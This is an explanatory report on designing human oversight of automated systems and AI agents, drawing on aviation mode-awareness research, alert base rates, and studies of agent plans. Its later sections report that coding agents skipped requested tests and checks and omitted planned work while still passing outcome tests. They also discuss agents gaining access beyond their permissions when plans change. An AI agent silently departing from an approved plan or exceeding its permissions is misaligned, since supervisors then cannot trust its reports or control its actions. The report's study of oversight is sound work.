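The agent can ask a question when it has found two plausible readings with different results and nothing in its records settles which is right. The bookkeeper can answer "Invoices dated in March, or due in March (12 more)?" in one word, but "Please clarify your request" leaves the bookkeeper to work out what was unclear. An approval prompt is not a substitute, because the bookkeeper can grant permission without learning which reading the agent chose.

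Clarifying questions can't replace showing the supervisor how the agent interpreted an instruction, because an agent asks only when it detects that something is missing. If it has confidently misread the instruction, it has no reason to ask, but a restatement can still expose the error.

### When many agents share one person

A question that takes ten seconds to answer is a small burden from one agent but a larger one from thirty. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. It may find the answer in old records, or it can ask the manager, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that does not depend on the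 answer, but not both. It can do either while its question waits, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds.

The model charges for every period of delay, every search, every question sent and every answer given. The aim is the lowest expected total. Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and a search finds it there with probability α, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

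q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. An agent with no other work should ask the manager after a certain number of failed searches, and that number depends on the penalty for interrupting. In one example from Wang and colleagues, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1. The agent should then ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is up to 1.5, but only after three failed searches if it is 8.

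An agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the reply, whereas a search would delay the work. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

They also prove that no score based on each task alone can always pick the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't in the records. Only the manager can supply the answer for task C. The table gives the expected total cost.

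| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A. Once C is also waiting, the manager should instead answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the manager free to answer C.

Calculating the best plan for many tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. It solves every pair of tasks exactly and adds a penalty to each question for the delay it causes others. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking.

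Most of that gain comes from each agent sensibly deciding for itself whether to search or ask. A version that ignored the other tasks was only 1.24% above the optimum. Coordination helps more as the number of tasks grows, and with 48 tasks it saved 12% compared with that version.

In a trial with language-model agents, coordination helped mainly when the manager was rarely available and searching took a lot of effort. A script played the manager, so the trial did not measure how interruptions affect a real person. The model also assumes that answers are always right and that agents never act on a guess. For a low-stakes task, a guess that the supervisor can correct later may be better than searching or asking.

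### Matching the confirmation to the stakes

How much evidence of understanding people seek depends on what a mistake would cost them. Brennan gives the example of a man arranging lunch by email, who needs a firm reply if he hates being stood up but not if he will be at the restaurant anyway. A designer can make the same judgement with a rough calculation. A confirmation is worth showing if

m × d × L > t

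where m is the chance that the system misunderstood, d is the chance that the supervisor would notice this from the confirmation, L is the loss if the mistake goes ahead, and t is the cost of reading. If the system can undo the action, L is only the cost of undoing it and starting again. If not, L is the full harm.

Suppose the agent misreads one instruction in 50, and the bookkeeper would catch half of these errors by reading a restatement, which takes five seconds. The bookkeeper would then catch one error per 100 instructions. If a mistake takes two minutes to fix, the restatement saves an average of 1.2 seconds per instruction and is not worth reading. If a mistake takes an hour to fix, the restatement saves 36 seconds and is worth reading. When the risk is a misreading, a word-for-word repetition of the instruction is almost never worth reading, even if mistakes take a long time to fix,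 because the bookkeeper would catch almost no errors from it.

The rule is to confirm more of the meaning as a misunderstanding becomes more costly, and to wait for a reply only when the system could not undo the result:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap mistake** | Confirm receipt and start, as when sorting invoices into folders | Show the interpretation and go ahead, as when sending a routine reminder |
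| **Costly mistake** | Show the interpretation and main assumptions, and start while the supervisor reads, as when reorganising a copy of the accounts | Show the interpretation and the consequence, and wait for a reply, as when paying suppliers |

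## Signalling mode changes and problems

An automated system may change how it carries out an instruction even when it has interpreted the instruction correctly. An autopilot climbing to a new altitude switches modes by itself to level off, and a pilot who misses the switch may give the next command assuming the old mode is still active. Signals for both mode changes and faults have to reach a supervisor who is usually busy with something else, but people learn to ignore signals that come too often.

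### Why supervisors miss mode changes

A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, steering and vertical flight, according to *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). Pilots see the active modes as short labels on the main flight display, such as "VNAV PTH" when the aircraft is following its programmed vertical path. A green box briefly surrounds a label when it changes. Boeing's researchers found that pilots still missed 30% to 40% of the changes.

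Many mode changes happen without a command from the pilot, and some follow an accidental one. In one incident that Rosenkrans recounts, a first officer cleaned the autopilot's control panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot out of the mode that was holding the altitude. Light turbulence masked the slow climb, and the crew noticed it only when an alarm sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude. In another, a Boeing 737 hit the wake of the aircraft ahead during a turn, and its steering mode changed. The crew flew about 70 degrees off course and learned of it from an air traffic controller.

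*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reviews an eye-tracking experiment by Björklund and colleagues that measured how often pilots check the mode labels. In twelve simulated flights of about an hour each, the modes changed 418 times, or about 35 times per flight. Pilots looked at 47% of the new labels within ten seconds and another 13% within twenty, but never looked at the remaining 40%.

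The pilots were not significantly better at checking the 247 changes they had caused than the 171 the automation had made by itself. They seem to neglect the labels in general, because they mostly watch what the aircraft is doing. In two other experiments in Sarter's review, the labels received 2.5% and 4.7% of pilots' visual attention. Altitude and airspeed move constantly and matter to almost every task, so the SEEV model would also predict far more looks at them than at a small label that changes every couple of minutes.

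Watching the aircraft is usually sensible, since a pilot who sees it level off at the right altitude has little need to read that it has done so, but a wrong mode may not affect the flight path until late. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated the confusion between descent angle and vertical speed that investigators suspected at Strasbourg. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches in the angle mode, and on one approach an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode. Ten of the twelve did not detect the high rate of descent until the aircraft was well off its path.

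Missed mode changes are only one source of automation surprises. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) cites a study of 184 surprises that crews reported between 1990 and 1994. Failure to detect or anticipate a mode change contributed to 20% of them, and mistakes in entering the flight plan contributed to 46%. Even perfect signalling would therefore not have prevented most of these surprises.

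### Labels that pilots saw but did not act on

A pilot also has to know what a mode does. In the early 1990s, researchers tested twenty experienced pilots on a training simulator for the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its programmed route. They filled the flight with situations that had caused trouble in earlier surveys and observations, to see whether pilots could apply their knowledge as well as recall it. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but they had gaps in their knowledge that could affect their performance in unusual and urgent ones. In the earlier work, pilots could often get the result they wanted without being able to explain why their input had produced it.

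Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens then studied where pilots look, in an experiment published in 2007. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew for an hour in a full simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) gives the route as San Francisco to Los Angeles and the participants as ten captains and ten first officers. The second pilot acted as an experimenter, so the results show what one pilot noticed, and a normal crew of two might have caught more.

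At three points in the flight, the researchers displayed a mode label that did not fit the situation. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each wrong label. Only one pilot, on one of the three occasions, noticed that anything was wrong.

This result is less damning than it seems, because the researchers changed only the label. The aircraft kept flying as it should, so pilots who trusted their altitude and speed over the label came to no harm. Another event in the same flight did have consequences. When the pilots entered a new cruise altitude, the system switched to a mode labelled "VNAV ALT", in which the aircraft does not start to descend until the pilot takes an extra step.

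Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent was due. Nine looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing, which leaves seven who did not look at it. Many of those who failed to descend on time were surprised and did not understand why it had happened.

A brighter or flashing label might have helped the seven who did not look. The nine who did look needed a label showing what the mode would do, or better knowledge of the modes. Designers therefore have to both attract attention and convey meaning, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

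### Cues for people who are looking elsewhere

Most automation displays require people to look straight at them. *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes experiments by Nadine Sarter and colleagues on two alternatives, touch and peripheral vision, which is good at detecting sudden changes in brightness or movement. Flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner while watching for mode changes they had not commanded and for other events, such as nearby traffic. Their flying workload ranged from none, with the autopilot on, to the demanding work of managing the automation.

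Nikolic and Sarter compared the standard label with a more conspicuous version of it and with a coloured strip across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster with either new display, and neither interfered with other visual tasks more than the standard label did. But pilots still missed many changes when they were busy. In a follow-up experiment, such cues were much harder to notice against a moving background of similar colour, which modern flight decks usually have.

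Sklar and Sarter tested a small vibrating device worn on the wrist, and Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) gives the main results. Of the 21 instructors, one third had only visual cues, one third only vibration, and one third both. The group with only visual cues noticed 83% of the mode changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Instructors with the device responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about one second faster.

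Vibration did not make pilots worse at following their flight path or spotting traffic. Its position on the inner or outer wrist indicated which of two kinds of change had occurred, and pilots confused the two in only 7 of 168 cases. However, pilots sometimes missed a vibration while using the arm that received it, and the aircraft's own vibrations might mask the signal in real flight.

The instructors in these experiments knew they had to detect mode changes. This may be why even the group with ordinary labels noticed 83% of the changes, while Björklund's pilots looked at only 60%. Vibration could help more in everyday flying, where pilots are less watchful. It could also help less once they have grown used to it.

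A more recent experiment seems to show that vibration also improves awareness of hazards. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and drone. In each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on the monitored vehicle. Participants saw these vehicles on camera feeds, felt their directions through a vest with 40 vibrating motors, or did both. After each trial, they rated their awareness and workload.

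| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Awareness ratings were significantly higher with the vest, with or without screens, and workload ratings did not differ significantly. However, people who wore the vest with the screens off could feel only where the hazards were, yet rated their awareness of the drone's situation as highly as people who could also see it. The ratings therefore seem doubtful as a measure of what people knew.

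This is partly due to how the score is calculated. It adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts a rating of the situation's demands. With the drone, the vest alone scored 5.5 points higher than the screens alone, and about 3.3 of those points came from lower demand ratings. A person with less to look at can therefore score higher without knowing more. Wang and colleagues asked participants to report the number and positions of the hazards, but their published results do not include the accuracy of these reports.

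The experiment also cannot show whether vibration gets a distracted person's attention, because a sound announced the hazards in every trial. Sklar and Sarter's experiment remains the better evidence for mode changes, since they counted what people noticed.

### Which changes need a strong signal

If every mode change caused a vibration, pilots on flights like those in Björklund's study would feel one about every 100 seconds. Most would only confirm that the automation had done what the pilots had just asked. It is better to reserve strong signals for changes that the supervisor did not command and that call for action, or for changes that end a protection the supervisor may be counting on. The rest can have a brief visual highlight.

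US certification guidance makes a similar distinction. As Rosenkrans explains, it suggests boxing or flashing a label for about ten seconds when a mode waiting in the background becomes active. It suggests considering a sound when the autopilot has to keep correcting for something unusual or is nearing the limit of what it can do. Some specialists call this "bark before bite", since the warning comes before the autopilot disconnects and leaves the pilot with an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. The crew of the China Airlines 747, whose autopilot was compensating for a failing engine, had no such warning.

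Crews can also call out mode changes themselves. According to a recommendation on crew procedures published by the FAA, Airbus and Boeing both advise pilots to announce mode changes aloud, but the research results are mixed. The benefit depends on whether pilots think about what they are announcing. The nine pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing could have read it aloud without thinking about what it meant.

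### What a mode display should say

A mode display should show what the system is doing, what it is trying to achieve, and what will make it stop or switch. The table compares short labels with fuller versions. The last two rows are invented.

| System | Short label | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 autopilot | VNAV ALT | Holding cruise altitude. Will not descend until you act. |
| Boeing 777 automatic throttle | HOLD | Not controlling speed. You set the thrust until you select another mode. |
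| Delivery robot | WAIT | Waiting for a van to move so that it can deliver by 11:00. Will take another street at 10:45. |
| AI agent paying invoices | DRAFT | Preparing the March payments. Will send none until you release the list. |

Feary and colleagues tested labels of this kind with airline pilots in an MD-11 simulator. Their display described what the aircraft was doing and its targets, instead of naming the control modes. One group had training in how the automation guides the aircraft vertically, a second had the training and the new display, and a third had neither. Training improved performance, and the new display improved it further.

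Everyone who used the new display also had the training, so the labels might help less without the training. The experiment also gives little support for including the third part of a label, the condition that will end the mode. The main argument for including it comes from events like the missed descent, where the pilots had to know that nothing would happen until they acted.

Longer labels take up space and reading time. The pilots in the 2007 experiment looked at the mode labels for an average of 0.4 seconds at a time, long enough to read a familiar abbreviation but hardly two sentences. But an abbreviation saves no time if it puzzles the reader. In another study that Sarter reviews, looks longer than eight seconds were rare and occurred when pilots seemed unsure what a label meant. A sensible compromise is to keep a short phrase in plain words on the display and add the ending condition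 when it is something the supervisor must do.

Designers can also reduce the number of modes. Boeing researchers presented a design for a future airliner with seven modes and labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". Software can help find modes that have no label. A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins ran a partial mathematical check on a simplified model of a regional jet's guidance system and found hidden modes and pilot inputs that the system ignored.

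### The Asiana crash at San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The accident shows that a mode change can remove a protection the crew is relying on, and that many other things usually have to go wrong as well for a crash to happen.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's reconstruction, the aircraft was too high on a visual approach in good weather, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode flies to the altitude the crew has selected. The crew had already set 3,000 feet, the altitude for breaking off the approach, and the aircraft was below it, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In response, the automatic throttle switched to "HOLD",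 a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control the speed.

The main flight display showed "HOLD", but none of the three pilots noticed the change. The pilot flying believed that the automatic throttle would maintain the speed. At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to the target of 137 knots, with the engines still idling and the aircraft sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute. Airline procedures required the crew to abandon such an approach, but they continued, and the speed dropped more than 30 knots below the target. A low-speed warning sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The crew did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late to avoid the crash.

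The label "HOLD" did not make the danger clear. It describes what happens to the thrust levers, but a pilot could take it to mean that the system was holding the speed. Mumaw and Billman use this mode to illustrate the difference between whether a pilot looked at the label and whether the pilot understood that the throttle would no longer manage the speed. The crew might not have read a clearer label either, since they also failed to monitor the airspeed indicator on the same display.

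The investigators gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to climb away. They listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor and criticised how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described it. Other factors were poor communication between the pilots, too little training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor on board, and fatigue. They also recommended work on a warning of low speed and height that would take the phase of flight into account and would not depend on anyone reading a mode label.

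### How often an alert is right

When a problem is rare, most alerts about it can be false even if the program raising them is accurate by most standards. Suppose a program checks 1,000 payments made by an AI agent, and 10 of them are faulty. The program flags 95% of the faulty payments, but also 5% of the sound ones. It therefore raises about 59 alerts, of which about 50 are false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
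|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty payments | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Sound payments | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

About 16% of alerts (9.5 / 59) are true. Most are false because sound payments outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among sound payments produces many false alerts.

Catching more faults would barely change the share of alerts that are true. A program that flagged every faulty payment would produce 59.5 alerts, of which 10 (17%) would be true. Reducing false alerts from 5% to 1% of sound payments would raise the share to 9.5 of 19.4, or 49%. Better automation lowers the share. If the agent improved until only one payment in 1,000 was faulty, and the checking program stayed the same, about 2% of its alerts would be true.

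An alert that is right 16% of the time can still be worth having. If each check takes two minutes, the bookkeeper can examine the 59 flagged payments in about two hours and find 9.5 of the 10 faults. Checking all 1,000 would take 33 hours. But this works only if the bookkeeper still takes the alerts seriously after dozens of false ones. If the bookkeeper opens only half of them, chosen at random, more than half of the faulty payments will go through.

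Frequent false alerts tend to make people less willing to act on any alert, including a true one. When a system often misses faults, people tend to stop assuming that no alert means no fault and watch the raw data themselves, so their other work suffers. Lowering the alert threshold to catch the last few faults also produces more false alerts, so the harm from ignored alerts may outweigh the benefit of the extra detections.

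A second, independent check can remove many false alerts before they reach the supervisor. If another program with the same accuracy checked the 59 flagged payments, it would pass on 9.5 × 0.95 = 9.0 true alerts and 49.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 false ones. About 78% of the remaining alerts would be true, but the combined system would miss one fault in ten instead of one in twenty. The gain would be much smaller if both programs made the same mistakes, for instance by relying on the same outdated supplier register.

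The alert can also show how likely it is to be true. Sarter describes displays that classify a failure as possible, probable or certain. When busy operators had to decide whether to interrupt their work, these displays helped them more than a plain alarm did. But in a test of warnings about conflicts between aircraft, graded alerts did not reduce the harm that frequent false alarms did to people's other tasks.

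### How many alerts a person can handle

The best-known guidance on alarm rates is Publication 191 from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. For a plant in steady operation, it rates an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, one every two minutes as probably too demanding, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. After a major disturbance, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, which is far below the hundreds that confronted the operators at Three Mile Island.

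By this standard, an alarm for each of Björklund's 35 mode changes an hour would be too demanding. The bookkeeper's 59 alerts, spread over an eight-hour day, would come about once every eight minutes, which is between "manageable" and "acceptable". But an average rate doesn't account for how long each alert takes to handle. At two minutes each, the 59 alerts would fill a quarter of the working day, which may be too much for someone with other duties. The limits are meant for plant operators, so they are only a starting point for other kinds of supervision.

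One fault should produce one alert where possible. If a network failure stops five delivery robots, the operator needs to know that the network is down, and five separate alarms would make that harder to see.

The timing of an alert matters too. Sarter summarises an experiment by McFarlane that compared several ways of interrupting people. Those who had to respond at once did so promptly but made more errors in the task they had left. When people could choose the moment, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but might put the interruption off for too long. An urgent fault therefore justifies an immediate interruption, while a less urgent one can wait for a convenient moment, provided the alert states a deadline and becomes harder to ignore as the deadline approaches.

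### Notifications that supervisors set themselves

Designers set alarms for conditions that are always abnormal, but a supervisor often wants to know about a condition that matters only today. Guerlain and Bullemer (1996) proposed user-initiated notifications, which would let process control operators specify a condition in advance and be notified when it occurred. An operator filling a tank could ask for a notification at 80% and do something else in the meantime. Without such a tool, the operator has to keep checking the level or temporarily move an alarm limit, and may forget to move it back.

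Notifications that a supervisor has asked for should take less effort to interpret than ordinary alarms, because the supervisor has already decided why the condition matters and probably what to do about it. A bookkeeper who has asked to be told if the account falls below €5,000 before Friday's wages are paid will know at once what the message means.

These notifications cannot replace alarms for dangerous faults, and neither can the rules that Whitlow and colleagues wanted supervisors to write in advance. The notifications should also look different from alarms, because a supervisor may have up to an hour to close a valve when a tank is full but must act immediately if it is leaking.

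Each request for notification should expire when its purpose has passed, since a notification about Friday's wages is useless on Monday. The supervisor should also be able to see which requests are still active. If the system can no longer check the condition behind a request, for instance because the level sensor has failed, it should report this immediately.

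## Previewing what the system will do next

A preview, the last of the four measures that Whitlow and colleagues proposed, shows what the system is about to do while the supervisor can still stop it. An alert, by contrast, usually arrives after something has changed. Without a preview, a supervisor who wants to know what comes next has to simulate the automation mentally from the mode, the targets and the surroundings. A preview saves that effort and lets the supervisor object before an action takes effect, which is usually easier than repairing the result.

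Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill (2019), in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*, note that people deal poorly with systems that respond late or slowly, and suggest preview displays as one aid. They do not test the suggestion, but they describe a case where people have to check in advance. A radio signal takes 4 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. If a picture showed a rover heading for a ditch, a command to stop would arrive at least 8 to 44 minutes after the rover took the picture. Rover drivers therefore send waypoints and a desired end state, which they have to check beforehand, and the rover finds its own way around obstacles.

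### How far ahead and in what detail

A preview has to reach far enough ahead for the supervisor to act on it. Suppose an operator looks at each delivery robot once a minute and needs 10 seconds to understand its next move and another 5 to stop it. If the preview covers the next 30 seconds, the operator has to look within 15 seconds of a wrong turn appearing in the preview to prevent it, and so catches only about a quarter of wrong turns (15/60). To catch all of them, the preview has to cover 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 seconds.

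A longer preview is less reliable, because parked vans and closed streets will change the later part of the route. Each revision to the preview also takes some of the supervisor's attention. A reasonable compromise is to show the near future in detail and the rest as milestones, such as "left into Mill Street in 40 seconds, at the customer's door by 10:50".

When the next action depends on something uncertain, the preview should include the condition, as in "will take Mill Street if the van has not moved by 10:45". One or two conditions are easy to follow, but with five the supervisor must again work out in their head what the robot will do. Alternatives are worth showing if the supervisor might choose one, such as a slower route that avoids a busy crossing.

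The display should also mark what has changed since the supervisor last looked. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) drew up design rules from 120 articles and revised them after trials with practitioners. They recommend showing present data beside what people expect to happen, and highlighting how predictions change over time. If a robot's estimated arrival time moves from 10:50 to 11:05 within five minutes, the robot is probably in trouble, but a supervisor who sees only the latest estimate could miss this. When a route changes after the supervisor has approved it, the display should mark the new part so that the supervisor doesn't have to compare two maps.

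### A descent seen from the side

A vertical profile display shows an aircraft's predicted path from the side and can also show the terrain below. In the Strasbourg accident, the aircraft descended at about 13 degrees instead of the planned 3.3. The display would have shown the predicted path descending about four times as steeply as planned and, if it included terrain, ending in the mountain.

A pilot can see that difference without knowing which mode is active. In Johnson and Pritchett's recreation of the error, most pilots noticed it late. A predicted path could have shown the problem soon after the mode changed, but this conclusion rests on geometry, and a busy pilot would still have to look at the display.

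How useful the line is also depends on how the software calculates it. A line that extends the aircraft's current motion will not show a planned levelling-off, and one that follows the programmed route can show a descent that will not happen. When Boeing 747 pilots missed their descent in the simulator, a line based on the programmed route would have sloped down on schedule, while one based on the active mode would have stayed level and revealed the mistake. A preview should therefore use the same mode and targets that will control the system.

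### A robot's next target

The natural preview for a vehicle is a route on a map, but a preview for a robot arm can be just the object it is going to pick up. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested such previews with 25 people who steered an arm with a joystick. Software estimated which object each person was aiming for and helped move the arm towards it. Without a preview, people had to infer the software's estimate from the arm's movement.

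One display drew a box around the estimated target, and another drew boxes around all the candidates and gave a confidence score for each. Two spoken versions gave similar information. After the arm grasped an object, the previews instead indicated where it would probably put the object down.

All four previews increased the share of time the software had the right target and reduced how often its estimate switched. They did not differ significantly from one another on either measure, so showing the alternatives and their scores brought no measurable gain over showing the target alone.

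People's preferences depended on the task. When they put groceries on a shelf, 52% preferred the display with all the candidates and 24% the single box. When they sorted recycling on a cluttered table, 16% preferred the display with all the candidates and 48% the single box. The single box was the only preview that significantly raised trust, and it did so only in the sorting task.

The participants were steering the arm throughout, so they were already paying attention to it. Someone supervising ten robots would look at each preview far less often. The study is still a reason to start by previewing the most likely next action and add alternatives only if they help with a decision.

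### A plan written by an AI agent

An AI agent can write out its whole plan before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people do with such plans. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The rest had to use it as written. Independently of this, about half checked each action during execution and could correct it, while the others let the agent run. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

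| | Agent ran alone | User checked each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan used as written | 54% | 53% |
| User could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was significant. Editing improved one flawed plan but damaged some good ones. When people could edit the three correct plans, the plans' scores fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. In a simple task about setting alarms, correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who could edit also found the work more mentally demanding, more hurried and more frustrating.

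The flawed plan that editing improved put two currency exchanges into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the second exchange. Nobody who had to use the plan as written got a correct result, though 80% to 89% of them had trusted it to work. Among people who could edit it, 10% to 13% got a correct result. The flaw was hard to see because the text was sensible and caused trouble only when the software turned each step into one action. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step, which would have exposed the missing exchange.

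The experiment's general measure of trust is less convincing. He and colleagues asked people whether a plan could lead to a correct outcome, but counted trust in any plan below the top grade as misplaced. The plan for the credit card task had a middling grade, but it led to a correct result 72% to 78% of the time when nobody edited it, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome.

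Even with a top-graded plan, 235 of 717 cases (33%) ended in a wrong result. The agent's plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but during execution it often picked an itinerary that did not fit the request. A preview of the plan could not have shown this error, because the agent had not yet chosen an itinerary. Checking each action raised correct results from 3–6% to 22–23%.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those of 2026, so its success rates are of historical interest. Users' tendency to accept plausible plans is likely to last longer. One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Better models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be just as hard to spot in a well-written plan.

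### Using the plan in place of checking

Some supervisors use the plan to judge the finished work as well. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they relied heavily on the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and the researchers cite five who did this. Reading a plan takes much less effort than reading code. One developer, who said "I just look at the plan," saw no need to know what happened between the plan and the result.

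*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reported something similar from interviews with ten software practitioners. One barely reviewed the finished code because it had already appeared in the plan. But six skimmed plans, skipped them or limited the time they spent reading them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the result.

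A supervisor who will test the result thoroughly can reasonably skim the plan, and one who has studied the plan may need to check less afterwards. The danger is that a supervisor will skim the plan and then skip the review, treating each as a reason to neglect the other. Both sets of interviews are small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common this is.

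A supervisor can rely on an agent's plan instead of checking its actions only if the plan is correct, the agent follows it and the supervisor has read it, none of which is guaranteed.

### When the plan looks right but is wrong

A plan often depends on facts that it does not mention. In an interview, one practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that overlooked a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. The restriction made the proposed design impossible, but a reader would have had no reason to suspect this from the plan's steps.

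A plan should state its assumptions beside the steps that depend on them. Waypoint, the planning tool that Felder and colleagues built, instructs the agent to label each important assumption as seen in the code, taken from a named outside source, or covered by a planned test. For an assumption with no support, the agent must say what will happen if it is false. The plan also lists which sources the agent inspected and which it could not reach. Before showing the plan, the agent rereads it for unstated assumptions.

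In an experiment, 16 developers each planned two new features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex). With Waypoint, they asked for tests or evidence more often (20 times versus 6) and made more corrections to what the software should do (15 versus 7). They also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions.

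Reviewing and revising the plan took longer, however, averaging 18.0 minutes instead of 8.2, including the agent's time to make revisions. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, but did no better on a short comprehension quiz. Better plans may have justified their greater confidence, but the experiment gives little evidence that they understood the plans better. It also compared two complete workflows, so the benefit of stating assumptions alone remains unclear.

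Only the assumptions that affect the result are worth listing, as with assumptions about an instruction. For example, a plan to pay a supplier should include the assumption that the supplier's new account number is genuine, but not that the invoices are in PDF format.

### When the system departs from the plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix software problems. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, repair it and test the repair. The study used three scores to measure how closely the agent followed the plan.

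- Coverage is the share of planned phases that occurred at all.
- Order is the share that first occurred in the planned sequence.
- Fidelity falls below 1 when the agent adds kinds of work that were not in the plan.

The overall score is (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). In one run, the agent found the code, repaired it and stopped, so it skipped two of the four phases. Coverage and order were both 0.5 and fidelity was 1, so the overall score was 0.63.

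Three of the four language models tended to skip reproducing the fault. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to repair the fault before reproducing it, one model usually still reproduced it first. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models, probably because the plan otherwise has less influence as the message history grows.

Some departures from the plan were harmless. One model often skipped reproducing the fault when a problem was easy, and each model failed some problems with a plan but solved them without one. A plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan. Forcing an agent to follow its plan exactly would therefore prevent some sensible departures. These plans came from the agent's standing instructions, so the results do not show how often agents depart from a plan that a person has approved.

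Felder and colleagues came closer to that question. They had agents carry out all 32 plans that their participants had accepted, then checked whether the agents followed the requests that participants had added. With Waypoint, which told the agent to record evidence for each planned check, the agents followed 31 of 33 requests. With the ordinary plan modes, they followed 11 of 18. The comparison is rough because the two sets of requests differed. Most of the missed requests were for tests or other checks, which never took place. All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, so a supervisor who saw only those results would not have known that the agent had left the planned web and mobile changes out of one program.

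The remedy is to compare the work with the approved plan and list the differences: steps skipped, changed, added or done in a different order. A list is more useful to a supervisor than a compliance score, because skipping a summary and skipping a safety check can lower the score equally. Each entry should give the reason and the effect, such as "did not test the mobile app because no test device was available; mobile users may see errors". Where possible, a separate program should compile the list, as with the list of changes in a status report.

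The system should alert the supervisor before acting on some changes of plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that an agent's permission boundaries should stay in place when its plan changes. An agent with permission to pay from one account should not gain access to another just because its new plan requires it. The supervisor should see a new preview with the change marked.

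### When the plan is too long to read

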